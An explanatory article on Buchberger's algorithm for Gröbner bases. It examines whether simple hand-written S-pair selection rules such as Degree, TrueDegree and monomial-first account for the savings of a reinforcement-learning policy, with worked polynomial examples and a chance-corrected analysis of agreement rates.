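# Testing whether simple hand-written rules explain the gains of a trained reinforcement-learning policy in a symbolic algorithm

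## Buchberger's algorithm and the policy trained to choose its pairs

Buchberger's algorithm, a procedure in computer algebra, turns a system of polynomial equations into an equivalent system whose solutions are easier to extract. Bruno Buchberger introduced it in his 1965 doctoral thesis, and general-purpose systems such as Mathematica, Maple and Sage rely on optimized versions of it. Its answer is correct on every input, but it doesn't specify which two polynomials to combine at each step, and a series of bad choices can multiply the work many times over. For decades, programmers made these choices using short rules that experts had written by hand. In *Learning Selection Strategies in Buchberger's Algorithm*, Peifer, Stillman and Halpern-Leistner (2020) trained a neural network to choose instead, and on random systems of a restricted kind it needed clearly fewer operations than the experts'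 rules.

The trained network outputs its choices without reasons. Those choices may follow a simple principle that the experts missed. If so, someone could write the principle down as a rule and get the same savings without the network. Or the savings may come from many small adjustments that no short rule captures. Researchers can test which explanation is right by running a hand-written rule in the network's place inside the same algorithm.

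### Polynomials, orderings and reduction

Solving a polynomial system means finding the values at which every polynomial in a list equals zero. A small example from Peifer and colleagues has two polynomials in two variables:

f₁ = x³ + y²  and  f₂ = x²y − 1.

Any common zero of f₁ and f₂ is also a zero of every combination a·f₁ + b·f₂, where a and b are arbitrary polynomials. These combinations form the ideal that f₁ and f₂ generate. Many other lists of polynomials generate the same ideal and so have the same common zeros, and some are far more convenient than others.

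Computing with polynomials in several variables requires a rule for which term comes first. A monomial is a product of powers of the variables, such as x²y, and its degree is the sum of the exponents, here 3. A monomial ordering ranks all monomials so that multiplying two of them by a third never changes which ranks higher. The ordering is chosen separately from the pairs, and Peifer and colleagues use the graded reverse lexicographic ordering, or grevlex. It ranks monomials by degree first. If two monomials have the same degree, the one with the smaller exponent in the last variable ranks higher, and ties are broken by the next-to-last variable, then by each earlier variable in turn. So x³ > x²y > xy² > y³, and with three variables y² ranks above xz. Most software offers grevlex and a couple of related orderings as defaults, but Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learning Fast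 Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* that a near-continuum of valid orderings exists.

Under a given monomial ordering, a polynomial's leading term is the one whose monomial ranks highest. The leading term is x³ in f₁ and x²y in f₂. Both polynomials are binomials, meaning they have exactly two terms. The larger term of a binomial is its lead and the smaller is its tail, so the tail of f₁ is y² and the tail of f₂ is −1.

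Reduction extends division with remainder to polynomials in several variables. To reduce a polynomial h by a list of polynomials G, the algorithm finds a g in G whose leading monomial divides a term of h, then subtracts the multiple of g that cancels this term. It repeats this step until no leading monomial in G divides any remaining term. The resulting polynomial is the remainder. Each subtraction counts as one polynomial addition, the unit Peifer and colleagues use to measure the amount of computation in a run.

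The trouble is that the remainder can depend on which g one happens to use. Take h = x³y. Subtracting y·f₁ leaves −y³, and nothing in the list reduces that further. Subtracting x·f₂ leaves x, which is also stuck. One polynomial has two different remainders, and their difference, y³ + x, belongs to the ideal although neither f₁ nor f₂ can reduce it. That difference is the S-polynomial of f₁ and f₂. In general, write LT for the leading term and L for the least common multiple of the two leading monomials. Then

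S(f, g) = (L / LT(f)) · f − (L / LT(g)) · g.

The two multipliers turn both leading terms into L, so the terms cancel. An S-pair, or simply a pair, is two polynomials that the algorithm has yet to combine in this way.

A list G of generators of an ideal is a Gröbner basis if the leading monomial of every nonzero polynomial in the ideal is a multiple of the leading monomial of some member of G. Every polynomial then has a unique remainder on division by G, and it belongs to the ideal exactly when that remainder is zero. The definition covers infinitely many polynomials, but Buchberger found a finite check: G is a Gröbner basis if and only if the S-polynomial of every pair in G reduces to zero.

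### The algorithm and the order of its pairs

The same check can be used to construct a Gröbner basis. Whenever an S-polynomial fails to reduce to zero, the algorithm adds the remainder to the list and continues checking.

1. Put the input polynomials in a list G, and every pair of them in a second list P.
2. Take one pair out of P and form its S-polynomial.
3. Reduce the S-polynomial by G.
4. If the remainder is not zero, add it to G, and add to P the pairs that it forms with the other members of G.
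5. Go back to step 2 unless P is empty, in which case G is a Gröbner basis.

In the example there is only one pair at the start. Its S-polynomial, y·f₁ − x·f₂ = y³ + x, takes one subtraction to form. Neither x³ nor x²y divides y³ or x, so it joins the list as f₃ and brings two new pairs with it. The pair (f₂, f₃) has the S-polynomial −x³ − y², and adding f₁ turns it into zero, at a cost of two additions in all. The pair (f₁, f₃) has the S-polynomial y⁵ − x⁴. Subtracting y²·f₃ leaves −x⁴ − xy², adding x·f₁ leaves zero, and the cost is three. P is now empty, the run has used six polynomial additions, and the Gröbner basis is

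x³ + y²,  x²y − 1,  y³ + x.

The new polynomial makes the system easy to solve. It gives x = −y³, and substituting this into x²y = 1 gives y⁷ = 1, so the system has seven solutions over the complex numbers.

Step 2 does not specify which pair to take, and the algorithm is correct whichever pair is chosen. Each polynomial that joins G has a leading monomial that no earlier leading monomial divides. A sequence of monomials with that property must be finite, so the algorithm stops under any order of pairs. When it stops, every S-polynomial reduces to zero, which is Buchberger's condition. Two orders may leave different lists G, but dropping redundant members and reducing the rest turns both lists into the same reduced Gröbner basis. Evans's thesis *Noncommutative Involutive Bases* gives the proof that every ideal has exactly one reduced Gröbner basis for a given monomial ordering.

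The order in which the algorithm processes pairs affects how much work it does. Consider three polynomials in one variable, x⁴ − 1, x³ − 1 and x³ − x, and suppose the algorithm processes every pair. If it starts with the second and third, their S-polynomial is x − 1. This divides everything in the ideal, so every later S-polynomial reduces to zero, and the run ends with four polynomials and six pairs. If it starts with the first and third, it adds x² − 1 to the list and still finds x − 1 later, so the run ends with five polynomials and ten pairs. In both cases, removing the redundant polynomials leaves only x − 1.

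Practical versions of the algorithm also skip pairs that must reduce to zero. One of Buchberger's criteria discards a pair whose leading monomials have no variable in common. In the example above, it would have skipped the pair (f₁, f₃) and avoided three of the six additions. Another discards the pair (f, g) when the leading monomial of some third polynomial h divides L and the pairs (f, h) and (g, h) have already been handled. These criteria give the order of the pairs a further effect, because a polynomial added early can eliminate pairs from the queue before the algorithm reduces them.

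Evans counted how many S-polynomials an implementation with both criteria processed for the input x³¹ − x⁶ − x − y, x⁸ − z and x¹⁰ − t. In grevlex order, it processed 320 with no selection strategy. The two best-known classical rules for choosing pairs, Normal and Sugar, reduced this to 61 and 54 respectively.

### The rules that experts wrote

Five rules serve as baselines for the trained network. Random picks any waiting pair with equal probability, and First takes the pairs in the order the algorithm created them. The other three select pairs that are expected to need little computation or to be useful.

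Normal, which Buchberger proposed in 1979, picks the pair whose L ranks lowest in the monomial ordering. *Letting Homogeneity Entropy Select S-Pairs in Buchberger's Algorithm* (Shafiq, England and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best pair to process would be one whose remainder has a small leading monomial, because a small monomial divides many others and so helps with many later reductions. Finding the remainder requires doing the computationally heavy reduction first. But L takes almost no computation, and it is an upper bound on the remainder's leading monomial, which never ranks above the leading monomial of the S-polynomial, which never ranks above L.

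Degree is a coarser version of the same idea and picks the pair whose L has the lowest degree. Under grevlex, which compares degrees first, Normal also picks a pair of lowest degree, so the two rules differ only in how they break ties. In the worked example, after f₃ has joined the list, L is x³y³ (degree 6) for the pair (f₁, f₃) and x²y³ (degree 5) for (f₂, f₃). Degree and Normal therefore both take (f₂, f₃), while First chooses by age alone.

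The bound can be loose. The binomials x¹⁰ − y and x¹⁰ − z have L = x¹⁰, so Degree selects this pair after any pair whose L has degree 9, even though their S-polynomial, z − y, has degree 1.

Normal tends to work well when all the terms of each polynomial have the same degree. Sugar, which dates from 1991, imitates what would happen if one had first padded the input with an extra variable to make that true. Each input polynomial starts with sugar equal to its degree. Multiplying by a term adds the term's degree, and adding two polynomials keeps the larger sugar, even when the high-degree terms cancel. In the example, f₃ = y³ + x has degree 3 but sugar 4, because it combines two cubics, each multiplied by a variable. The pair (f₂, f₃) therefore has sugar 6, while Degree assigns it 5. Sugar picks the pair with the lowest sugar and uses Normal to break ties.

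None of these rules uses the S-polynomial. One practical reason, according to Shafiq and colleagues, is that forming an S-polynomial just to inform the choice may be wasted work, because the criteria for skipping pairs delete some pairs before they are processed.

*Feature Engineered Reinforcement Learning for S-pair Selection in Buchberger's Algorithm* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports tests of all five rules on 2,000 random ideals, each with ten generators of degree up to 15 in three variables. The generators were general polynomials, not limited to two terms. The average amount of work was 6,421 for Random, 3,646 for First, 1,930 for Sugar, 1,322 for Degree and 1,176 for Normal. Degree and Normal therefore took about four fifths less work than Random. Nobody knows how much more an optimal strategy would save, because no strategy is known to be optimal.

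### Pair selection as a reinforcement-learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. This suits the choice of pairs because supervised learning would need examples with the best pair marked, which no one can supply.

Peifer and colleagues fit the algorithm into this scheme by defining the state as the current list of polynomials together with the pairs still waiting. An action is the choice of one of those pairs. The reward for a step is minus the number of polynomial additions it uses, counting both the subtraction that forms the S-polynomial and those that reduce it. An episode is a complete run from a new random input until no pairs remain, so its rewards add up to minus the total number of additions. In the worked example, the three steps earn −1, −2 and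 −3, for an episode total of −6. The policy is the trained network that scores the waiting pairs and picks one.

The reward for a single step is a poor measure of how good the step was. A pair that takes a lot of computation to reduce may yield a polynomial that shortens twenty later reductions, while a pair that takes little may add a useless polynomial that creates new pairs. Each choice also changes which pairs are available next. Bunch and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning to monomial orderings, call the pair-selection setting highly non-stationary and say its computational demands limit large experiments.

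The standard remedy is a value function, an estimate V(s) of the reward still to come from a state s. With it one can work out the advantage of an action, meaning how much better things went than expected. If the action earns the reward r and leads from state s to state s′, then its one-step advantage is

A = r + V(s′) − V(s).

Usually a second neural network learns V alongside the policy. Peifer and colleagues instead computed V(s) by letting the Degree rule finish the run from state s, counting the additions, and taking the negative of that count. Suppose Degree would need 40 more additions from s. The policy picks a pair that takes 5 additions to process, and Degree would need 30 more from the new state. The advantage is −5 − 30 + 40 = 5, so picking that pair and then following Degree saves 5 additions compared with following Degree from s.

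The policy therefore learned at each step from its difference to Degree, which ties the training signal closely to the comparison that matters later. When the one-step advantages are added up over an episode, every intermediate V cancels, leaving the computation Degree needs on that input minus the computation the policy needs. This holds only roughly in practice, because implementations usually discount later steps a little and blend neighbouring advantages. In a survey of machine learning for symbolic computation (*SC-Square*, 2022), England notes that the stated purpose of the Degree runs was to reduce variability, but finds it equally compelling that they let training judge a choice by its effect on the rest of the computation. England adds that the runs greatly increase the computation needed for training.

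The advantages feed into proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a widely used training method. PPO lets the current policy play a batch of episodes and then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Large jumps on the evidence of one batch tend to wreck a policy, so PPO limits them. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

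min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the value in the retraining by Shafiq and colleagues, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further benefit until the next batch. Their training used 250 random ideals per batch and went on until performance levelled off.

### What goes into the network

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, but polynomials vary in size. The S-polynomial of two ten-term polynomials can have eighteen terms, and the polynomials tend to get longer as the algorithm runs. Peifer and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on binomials. When the lead terms of two binomials cancel, at most the two tails are left. Each reduction step then replaces one term with a multiple of a single tail, so every polynomial in the run has at most two terms. The coefficients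 cannot grow either, because the arithmetic is in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime. England describes the set-up as free of both term swell and coefficient swell.

A binomial in three variables has two monomials with three exponents each, so a pair of binomials has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 exponents. The network receives only these 12 whole numbers for each pair, not the coefficients. For f₁ and f₂ above, which have only two variables, the input would be eight numbers: (3, 0) and (0, 2) for the first polynomial, and (2, 1) and (0, 0) for the second.

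The network is small, with about 1,800 adjustable weights. The twelve exponents feed a single hidden layer of 128 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive. The 128 results combine into one number, the score of the pair. The same network scores every waiting pair separately, so it can handle a list that grows and shrinks during the run. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each pair's score by the sum of these exponentials over all waiting pairs.

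The training inputs came from random generators with labels such as "3-20-10 weighted". The numbers stand for three variables, a maximum degree of 20 and ten binomials in the starting list, and "weighted" refers to how the generator draws the degrees of the monomials. Each policy is trained on one such distribution and then tested on new ideals from it.

### How much the policy saves

On 10,000 ideals from the distribution 3-20-10 weighted, the policy of Peifer and colleagues needed 85.6 polynomial additions on average, while the Degree strategy needed 136. The difference, about 50 additions per ideal or 37% of Degree's average, is the learned gain that any explanation of the policy has to account for. Across four distributions of binomials, the gain ranged from 22% to 37%.

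These margins are large for a problem specialists had worked on since the 1970s, but they hold for random binomials of fixed size, and England pointed out in 2022 that performance on real problems had yet to be observed. The most direct evidence that the result does not depend on one set-up comes from Shafiq and colleagues, who retrained the policy in November 2026. They kept the 2020 method but trained it on polynomials of general form, giving the network only the first three monomials of each. The policy still beat all the classical rules on four of five distributions. For example, with ten generators of degree up to 10 in three variables, its average cost was 172, against 278 for Normal and 312 for Degree. It lost on the distribution with only three generators, where its average cost was 233, against 196 for Normal. Shafiq and colleagues attributed this to a lack of choice, since only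 three to five pairs were waiting at any step.

The count of additions omits the time spent choosing pairs, which is longer with a network than with the classical rules. In their timings on the easiest distribution, the retrained policy averaged 58 additions to Normal's 61 but was slower, taking 2.53 seconds for 2,000 ideals against 2.09. On the distribution with the larger gain, it was faster, taking 8.27 seconds against 12.56. The policy saves time overall only when avoiding additions saves more time than choosing pairs with the network adds, which is a practical reason to want its strategy as a rule that is fast to compute.

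Like Degree, the rule it beats, the policy assigns each pair a number based only on its two polynomials, without regard to the rest of the list, and the algorithm takes the pair with the best number. Degree computes that number from the two leads, which are six of the twelve exponents. The network also takes the tails as input, and leads and tails together determine which monomials can appear in the S-polynomial. For f₁ and f₂, the multiplier y turns the tail y² into y³, and the multiplier x turns the tail −1 into −x. The question is how the policy uses the twelve exponents to save 50 additions per ideal compared with Degree.

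## Writing a candidate rule that can be run

The policy's 1,800 weights are hard to interpret, so the first description of its strategy came from looking at its choices. *Learning selection strategies in Buchberger's algorithm* reports that the policy mimics Degree, tends to pick pairs whose S-polynomial is a monomial (a single term), and tends to pick pairs whose S-polynomial has low degree.

Buchberger's algorithm needs exactly one pair at every step, and the list of regularities doesn't always determine which one. For example, it doesn't rank a pair whose least common multiple L has the lowest degree against a pair whose S-polynomial is a monomial. The regularities also overlap. The degree of an S-polynomial never exceeds the degree of L, so a policy that only copied Degree would also pick many S-polynomials of low degree.

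To run in the policy's place, a rule must assign a value to every waiting pair, choose the pair with the smallest value, and settle ties. It can use only information the algorithm has before making the choice. The classical Sugar rule meets these requirements. It breaks ties first by degree and then by the monomial ordering, as described in *An analysis of inhomogeneous signature-based Gröbner basis computations* (Eder, 2012).

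Peifer and colleagues wrote two rules based on their observations. TrueDegree picks the pair whose S-polynomial has the lowest degree. The monomial-first rule follows Degree, except that it first takes any pair whose S-polynomial has a single term. Each rule isolates one way the policy seemed to depart from Degree, so running them separately can show which departure accounts for more of the savings.

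TrueDegree is defined without a tie-break, and ties are common. Ten binomials of degree up to 20 form 45 pairs before any elimination, and the degree of L is a whole number no larger than 40, so some pairs must tie under Degree. The choice among tied pairs matters. Normal differs from Degree only in its tie-break, yet it needed about 11% less computation on average on one distribution tested by Shafiq and colleagues. Anyone who reruns TrueDegree has to add a tie-break, which may account for part of the result.

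### The degree of a binomial's S-polynomial

For binomials, the quantity that TrueDegree minimises has a short formula. Let ℓ be the degree of L for the pair (f, g). Let the drop of a binomial be the degree of its lead minus the degree of its tail, and write d_f and d_g for the drops of f and g. Under grevlex, a drop is never negative.

Kudo and Yokoyama (2024), in *Degree bounds and synchronization in Gröbner basis computations for affine semi-regular systems*, call ℓ the degree of the S-pair and note that the multiples of f and g in the S-polynomial both have exactly this degree. Multiplying by a monomial raises the degree of both terms by the same amount. The tail that comes from f therefore has degree ℓ − d_f, and the tail that comes from g has degree ℓ − d_g. The leads cancel, only the tails remain, and the larger of their degrees is the degree of the S-polynomial:

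deg S(f, g) = ℓ − min(d_f, d_g).

The formula fails only when the two remaining tails have the same monomial and the same coefficient, because they then cancel too and the S-polynomial is zero. If they share the monomial but have different coefficients, they merge into one term of the same degree and the formula holds.

The smaller drop determines the S-polynomial's degree, so that degree falls far below ℓ only if both binomials have tails of much lower degree than their leads. A homogeneous binomial, whose two terms have equal degree, has drop zero and keeps the S-polynomial at degree ℓ whatever the other binomial is. If all the inputs are homogeneous, every polynomial in the run is homogeneous too, and TrueDegree ranks all pairs with a non-zero S-polynomial exactly as Degree does. Eder notes that, for polynomials of any length, the degree of L equals the degree of the S-polynomial if the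 polynomials are homogeneous and is otherwise only an upper bound. TrueDegree can therefore improve on Degree only through differences between the degrees of leads and tails, or through its tie-break.

In longer polynomials, the second-highest term replaces the tail, and the formula gives only an upper bound because the highest surviving terms may cancel. For binomials, TrueDegree only adds and compares exponents and checks the coefficients to catch a zero. Because it forms no S-polynomials in advance, it largely avoids the usual objection to such rules, that the work is wasted if elimination later discards the pair.

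### A queue on which the two rules disagree

Take three binomials in grevlex order, with x ranked above y and y above z:

g₁ = x³y + z,  g₂ = xy³ + y,  g₃ = x³z + y²z².

All three leading terms have degree 4. Both terms of g₃ have degree 4, and x³z is the leading term because it has the smaller exponent of z. The drops are 3 for g₁, 3 for g₂ and 0 for g₃.

| Pair | L | Degree of L | Smaller drop | S-polynomial | Degree of S-polynomial |
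|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (g₁, g₂) | x³y³ | 6 | 3 | y²z − x²y | 3 |
| (g₁, g₃) | x³yz | 5 | 0 | z² − y³z² | 5 |
| (g₂, g₃) | x³y³z | 7 | 0 | x²yz − y⁵z² | 7 |

The pair (g₂, g₃) never enters the queue. When g₃ joins the list, the algorithm discards this pair because its L, x³y³z, is divisible by x³yz, the L of (g₁, g₃). This test is one of the Gebauer–Möller criteria, a standard set of elimination tests that Shafiq and colleagues use in their implementation. The remaining pairs are (g₁, g₂) and (g₁, g₃). Degree selects (g₁, g₃) because its L has degree 5, while the L of (g₁, g₂) has degree 6. TrueDegree selects (g₁, g₂) because its S-polynomial has degree 3, while the S-polynomial of (g₁, g₃) has degree 5.

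None of the three leads divides any term of either S-polynomial, so whichever one the algorithm forms first joins the list unreduced. TrueDegree's choice adds a polynomial with leading monomial x²y. This divides x³y, the lead of g₁, so g₁ is no longer needed in the final basis. Degree's choice adds one with leading monomial y³z², which divides none of the existing leads.

The reason for the difference lies in how each rule estimates the result of a reduction. Shafiq and colleagues write the bounds behind Normal as a chain, where LM stands for the leading monomial and ≤ for the monomial ordering:

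LM(reduced S-polynomial) ≤ LM(S-polynomial) ≤ L.

Under grevlex, the same chain holds for the degrees. Ideally, a selection rule would minimise the left end. Degree minimises the right end, and TrueDegree minimises the middle, which is at least as close to the left end. The middle and right end differ by the smaller drop. In the example, the degree of L is 3 higher than that of the S-polynomial for (g₁, g₂) and equal to it for (g₁, g₃), so Degree and TrueDegree rank the two pairs in opposite orders.

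A tighter bound can still be misleading. In the earlier run, with f₂ = x²y − 1 and f₃ = y³ + x, the S-polynomial −x³ − y² has degree 3 and its only competitor has degree 5, yet the degree-3 polynomial reduced to zero and added nothing to the list. TrueDegree cannot account for this because it does not perform the reduction.

### When the S-polynomial is a monomial

Two binomials can also have an S-polynomial with a single term. For example, x³y + x² and xy³ + 2y² have L = x³y³, so the multipliers are y² and x², and they turn the tails into x²y² and 2x²y². Subtracting leaves −x²y². This happens when the lead's exponents minus the tail's are the same for both binomials, here (1, 1), and the coefficients don't cancel.

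The two new rules can lead to different choices when such a pair is waiting, since its S-polynomial is a monomial of degree 4. If another waiting pair had a two-term S-polynomial of degree 3, TrueDegree would select that pair, while the monomial-first rule would select the pair with the monomial.

It makes sense to take monomials early because, as Shafiq and colleagues explain, a monomial in the list removes every multiple of itself from later polynomials. A binomial replaces the term it cancels with another term, which may need further reduction. In systems of binomials, reducing a single term by a binomial always leaves a single non-zero term, so a monomial S-polynomial cannot reduce to zero while the list contains only binomials. It is therefore certain to add a monomial to the list, whereas an S-polynomial with two terms may reduce to zero and add nothing.

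The first monomial also changes the rest of the run. When the algorithm pairs it with a binomial, the lead terms cancel and leave only a multiple of the binomial's tail, so this S-polynomial is a monomial too. The exception in the monomial-first rule may therefore first apply after one lucky match and then apply to many of the new pairs.

Shafiq and colleagues followed up the 2020 observations with another rule based on the S-polynomial. Their Homogeneity Entropy strategy computes the Shannon entropy of the degrees of each S-polynomial's terms and picks the pair with the lowest value. If pᵢ is the share of terms with degree i, the entropy is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The strategy breaks ties with First, the rule that picks the oldest pair. In the example it agrees with TrueDegree, since both terms of y²z − x²y have degree 3 (entropy 0) and the terms of z² − y³z² have different degrees (entropy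 1). But a binomial's entropy can only be 0 or 1, so the tie-break would decide many of the selections in binomial systems. Shafiq and colleagues saw a similar problem on benchmark systems with longer polynomials, where many pairs had nearly the same entropy and First then made poor choices.

### Which rules the network can compute

The network's design alone narrows the search for a rule. The score of a pair depends only on its twelve exponents, so it doesn't change while the pair waits, and the policy ranks any two waiting pairs the same way throughout the run. A program can therefore compute each score once and keep the queue sorted by it.

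This excludes Sugar, which depends on how the algorithm arrived at a polynomial. In the earlier example, y³ + x has sugar 4, but its sugar would be 3 if it had been one of the inputs. The network would receive the same exponents in both cases. Bigatti, Caboara and Robbiano (2009), in *Computing Inhomogeneous Groebner Bases*, give a similar example where degrees and sugars are pairs of numbers. The binomial y₁²x₁x₂ − y₁³x₂ has sugar (4, 1) or (4, 2), depending on the sugar of the polynomial used to reduce its predecessor. No function of the exponents alone can compute sugar, so the policy cannot be computing it. The policy may still pick the same pair as Sugar at many steps, since sugar often equals degree.

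Similarly, the network cannot implement First, because the exponents don't record when a pair was created. The network also has no access to the rest of the list. It cannot compute which S-polynomial has the smallest remainder, which reduction needs the fewest additions, or which new polynomial would eliminate the most waiting pairs. It also cannot follow one rule while the queue is long and another when it is short. If the policy behaves as though it used such information, it must be responding to some pattern in the exponents that usually accompanies that information.

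The network's input omits coefficients, which is a narrower limitation. If the 2 in xy³ + 2y² were a 1, the S-polynomial with x³y + x² would be zero instead of a monomial, but the network's input would be the same. On random systems, such cancellations should be rare at the start of a run, because Shafiq and colleagues work in a field of 32,003 elements, where two independently drawn non-zero coefficients agree about once in 32,000 times. However, on systems whose binomials all have the form "monomial minus monomial", every such match cancels completely, and a policy that selected pairs with matching exponents would keep producing zeros.

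Monomials can cause another ambiguity. Shafiq and colleagues describe a version of the network for longer polynomials that fills the places of missing terms with zeros. With two places per polynomial, the monomial x²y and the binomial x²y − 1 would give the network the same input. This cannot happen if none of the starting polynomials has a constant term, because every polynomial in the run is then zero when all the variables are zero, so no constant term can arise.

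TrueDegree is well within the network's reach. Write (u)₊ for the last step in a hidden unit, which gives u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and let a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃ be the exponents of the leads of f and g. The degree of L is the sum of the larger exponents, and the larger of a and b equals b + (a − b)₊. In the same way, the smaller of the two drops equals d_g − (d_g − d_f)₊. Substituting both into the degree formula gives

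deg S(f, g) = (a₁ − b₁)₊ + (a₂ − b₂)₊ + (a₃ − b₃)₊ + (d_g − d_f)₊ + deg(tail of g).

For (g₁, g₂), this is 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3, as in the table. Five of the 128 hidden units can compute it, one for each term, and a negative weight on the result gives the pair of lowest degree the highest score. Degree needs four units, three for the differences and one for the sum of the b's. The network can therefore represent either rule exactly, except that it cannot detect when an S-polynomial is zero. Training may have produced weights close to one of these solutions, or a different function that often ranks the same pair first.

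## Counting how often the policy's choices match a rule

If the trained weights computed Degree or TrueDegree, the policy's highest-scoring pair in every state would be one that the rule allows. A simple check is to record the policy's runs, apply the rule to each state, and count the matches. Peifer and colleagues did this over 10,000 runs and reported three rates.

| What the policy did | Steps included in the count | Rate |
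|---|---|---|
| Picked a pair that Degree could choose | All steps | 43.5% |
| Picked a pair whose S-polynomial has the lowest degree in the queue | All steps | 48.3% |
| Picked a pair whose S-polynomial is a monomial | Steps with at least one such pair waiting | 31.7% |

The first row uses "could" because pairs can tie. If five pairs share the lowest degree of L, picking any of the five counts as a match. A version of Degree with a fixed tie-break would match the policy no more often than this. At the other 56.5% of steps, the policy chose a pair that Degree would not choose under any tie-break.

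The rates are too far below 100% for the policy to be a copy of any of the three rules. They don't show how much each rule contributes to the policy's choices. Shafiq and colleagues refer readers to section 5.4.3 of Peifer's 2021 Cornell thesis for a more detailed account.

### Agreement by chance

A program that picks pairs at random also matches a rule some of the time. If n pairs are waiting and k of them tie for the rule's best value, a random pick matches with probability k/n. Chance agreement, C, is the average of k/n over the states the policy visited.

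Here is an invented example with four states:

| State | Waiting pairs (n) | Pairs tied for best (k) | k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The average is C = 1.80/4 = 45%. Each state counts equally because the program makes one choice per state, however long the queue is. Dividing all the tied pairs by all the waiting pairs would incorrectly give 8/36, or 22%. If the policy matches the rule in three of the four states, its agreement rate A is 75%, and random picking would achieve more than half of that.

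The usual correction imagines a policy that follows the rule at a share q of its steps and picks at random at the rest. Its agreement rate would be A = q + (1 − q)·C, and solving for q gives

q = (A − C) / (1 − C).

In the example, q = 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. A value of 0 means the policy matches the rule as often as random picking does, and a negative value means it matches less often.

The correction also removes the effect of steps at which the policy had no real choice. Every policy matches the rule when only one pair is waiting or all the waiting pairs tie. If such steps make up a share s of the total, and A′ and C′ are the two rates on the remaining steps, then A − C = (1 − s)(A′ − C′) and 1 − C = (1 − s)(1 − C′). The factor 1 − s cancels, so q is the same with or without these steps.

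Peifer and colleagues didn't report chance agreement, C, and how to interpret their rates depends heavily on it. If C were 10% for Degree, the 43.5% would give q = 37%. If C were 40%, q would be only 6%. The ranking of the rules is also uncertain, because each rule has its own ties and so its own C. If C were 15% for Degree and 30% for TrueDegree, the corrected values would be 34% and 26%, reversing the order of the raw rates.

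The chance agreement rate C is hard to guess from the set-up. Ten binomials form up to 45 pairs, so C may be low early in a run. It rises as the queue shrinks, and with five pairs waiting, a random pick matches any given rule 20% of the time, or more often if the rule ranks several pairs equally first.

A policy is most likely to match a rule by chance when the rule has few possible values. The entropy rule is an extreme case because it takes only two values on binomials. If every waiting pair has an S-polynomial with entropy 1, any choice counts as a match. A policy could therefore agree with the entropy rule on most steps without being sensitive to entropy.

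### Choices that match more than one rule

The three rates also can't be added, because one choice can count towards several of them. For example, the earlier pair x³y + x² and xy³ + 2y² has an L of degree 6, and its S-polynomial is a monomial of degree 4. If no other waiting pair has an L of degree below 6 or an S-polynomial of degree below 4, picking this pair counts as a match in all three rows of the table.

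The policy's choices match Degree 43.5% of the time and TrueDegree 48.3% of the time, but the published figures don't include how often they match both. If no choice matched both rules, 91.8% of choices would match one of them and 8.2% would match neither. If every choice that matched Degree also matched TrueDegree, 51.7% would match neither. There is some overlap, because choices at steps with a single waiting pair always match both rules, but the published rates don't narrow the range further.

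A policy that only imitated Degree would also take many S-polynomials of low degree. The rate at which Degree's own choices match TrueDegree on the same states is therefore a better baseline than random picking for testing whether the trained policy favours such S-polynomials for their own sake. If Degree's rate were 45%, say, the trained policy's 48.3% would be weak evidence of a separate preference.

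A cleaner test uses only states in which no waiting pair satisfies both rules, such as the earlier queue with g₁, g₂ and g₃. Counting how often the policy follows each rule in these states would distinguish between the two explanations. The test needs inhomogeneous systems because the two rules are essentially the same on homogeneous ones.

### The direction and strength of a preference

Unlike the other two rates, the rate for monomials is calculated over only the steps at which a monomial was available. The policy passed over the monomial at 68.3% of those steps. The monomial-first rule always picks a monomial when one is available, so it disagrees with the policy at most of the steps where its exception applies.

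The policy may still prefer monomials, as Peifer and colleagues reported. Whether 31.7% reflects such a preference depends on how many of the waiting pairs would yield a monomial. If one in twenty would, random picking would choose such a pair 5% of the time, and the policy's rate would be about six times that. If half would, random picking would choose one 50% of the time, and 31.7% would indicate avoidance. Monomial pairs can become this common once a first monomial has joined the list.

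A rule can prefer monomials without always picking them first. It could start from TrueDegree and subtract a bonus b from the degree of any S-polynomial that is a monomial. Suppose one waiting pair's S-polynomial is a monomial of degree 4 and another's is a two-term polynomial of degree 3. With b = 0, the rule picks the two-term polynomial, as TrueDegree would. With b = 2, the monomial's value falls to 2, so the rule picks it. With a very large b, the rule picks every available monomial first. If a policy picks monomials more often than chance but passes over most of them, a moderate b would match its choices better than either extreme.

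Random sampling can also make a preference look weaker than it is. During training, PPO samples each choice from the softmax probabilities. Suppose the network has learned TrueDegree exactly and scores each pair as minus the degree of its S-polynomial. In the queue where (g₁, g₂) has degree 3 and (g₁, g₃) has degree 5, it would pick (g₁, g₂) with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The other 12% of choices would count as mismatches, although the network ranks the pairs exactly as the rule does. Taking the highest-scoring pair at every step removes these mismatches, so comparing agreement rates requires knowing whether the choices were sampled.

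### Why matching choices need not mean matching cost

Even a perfectly corrected agreement rate would not explain the learned gain, because it weights every step equally and some mismatches don't change the number of additions. In the worked example with f₁ and f₂, the algorithm first has one pair to choose from, then two, then one. Degree takes (f₂, f₃) at the second step. A policy that took (f₁, f₃) instead would still use six additions, because both S-polynomials reduce to zero and leave the list unchanged. Its agreement rate with Degree would be 2/3 and chance agreement would be (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 5/6, so the corrected value would be −1, the lowest possible in this example.

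Other mismatches determine how many pairs the whole run takes. With x⁴ − 1, x³ − 1 and x³ − x, one poor first choice raises that number from six to ten, whatever choices follow.

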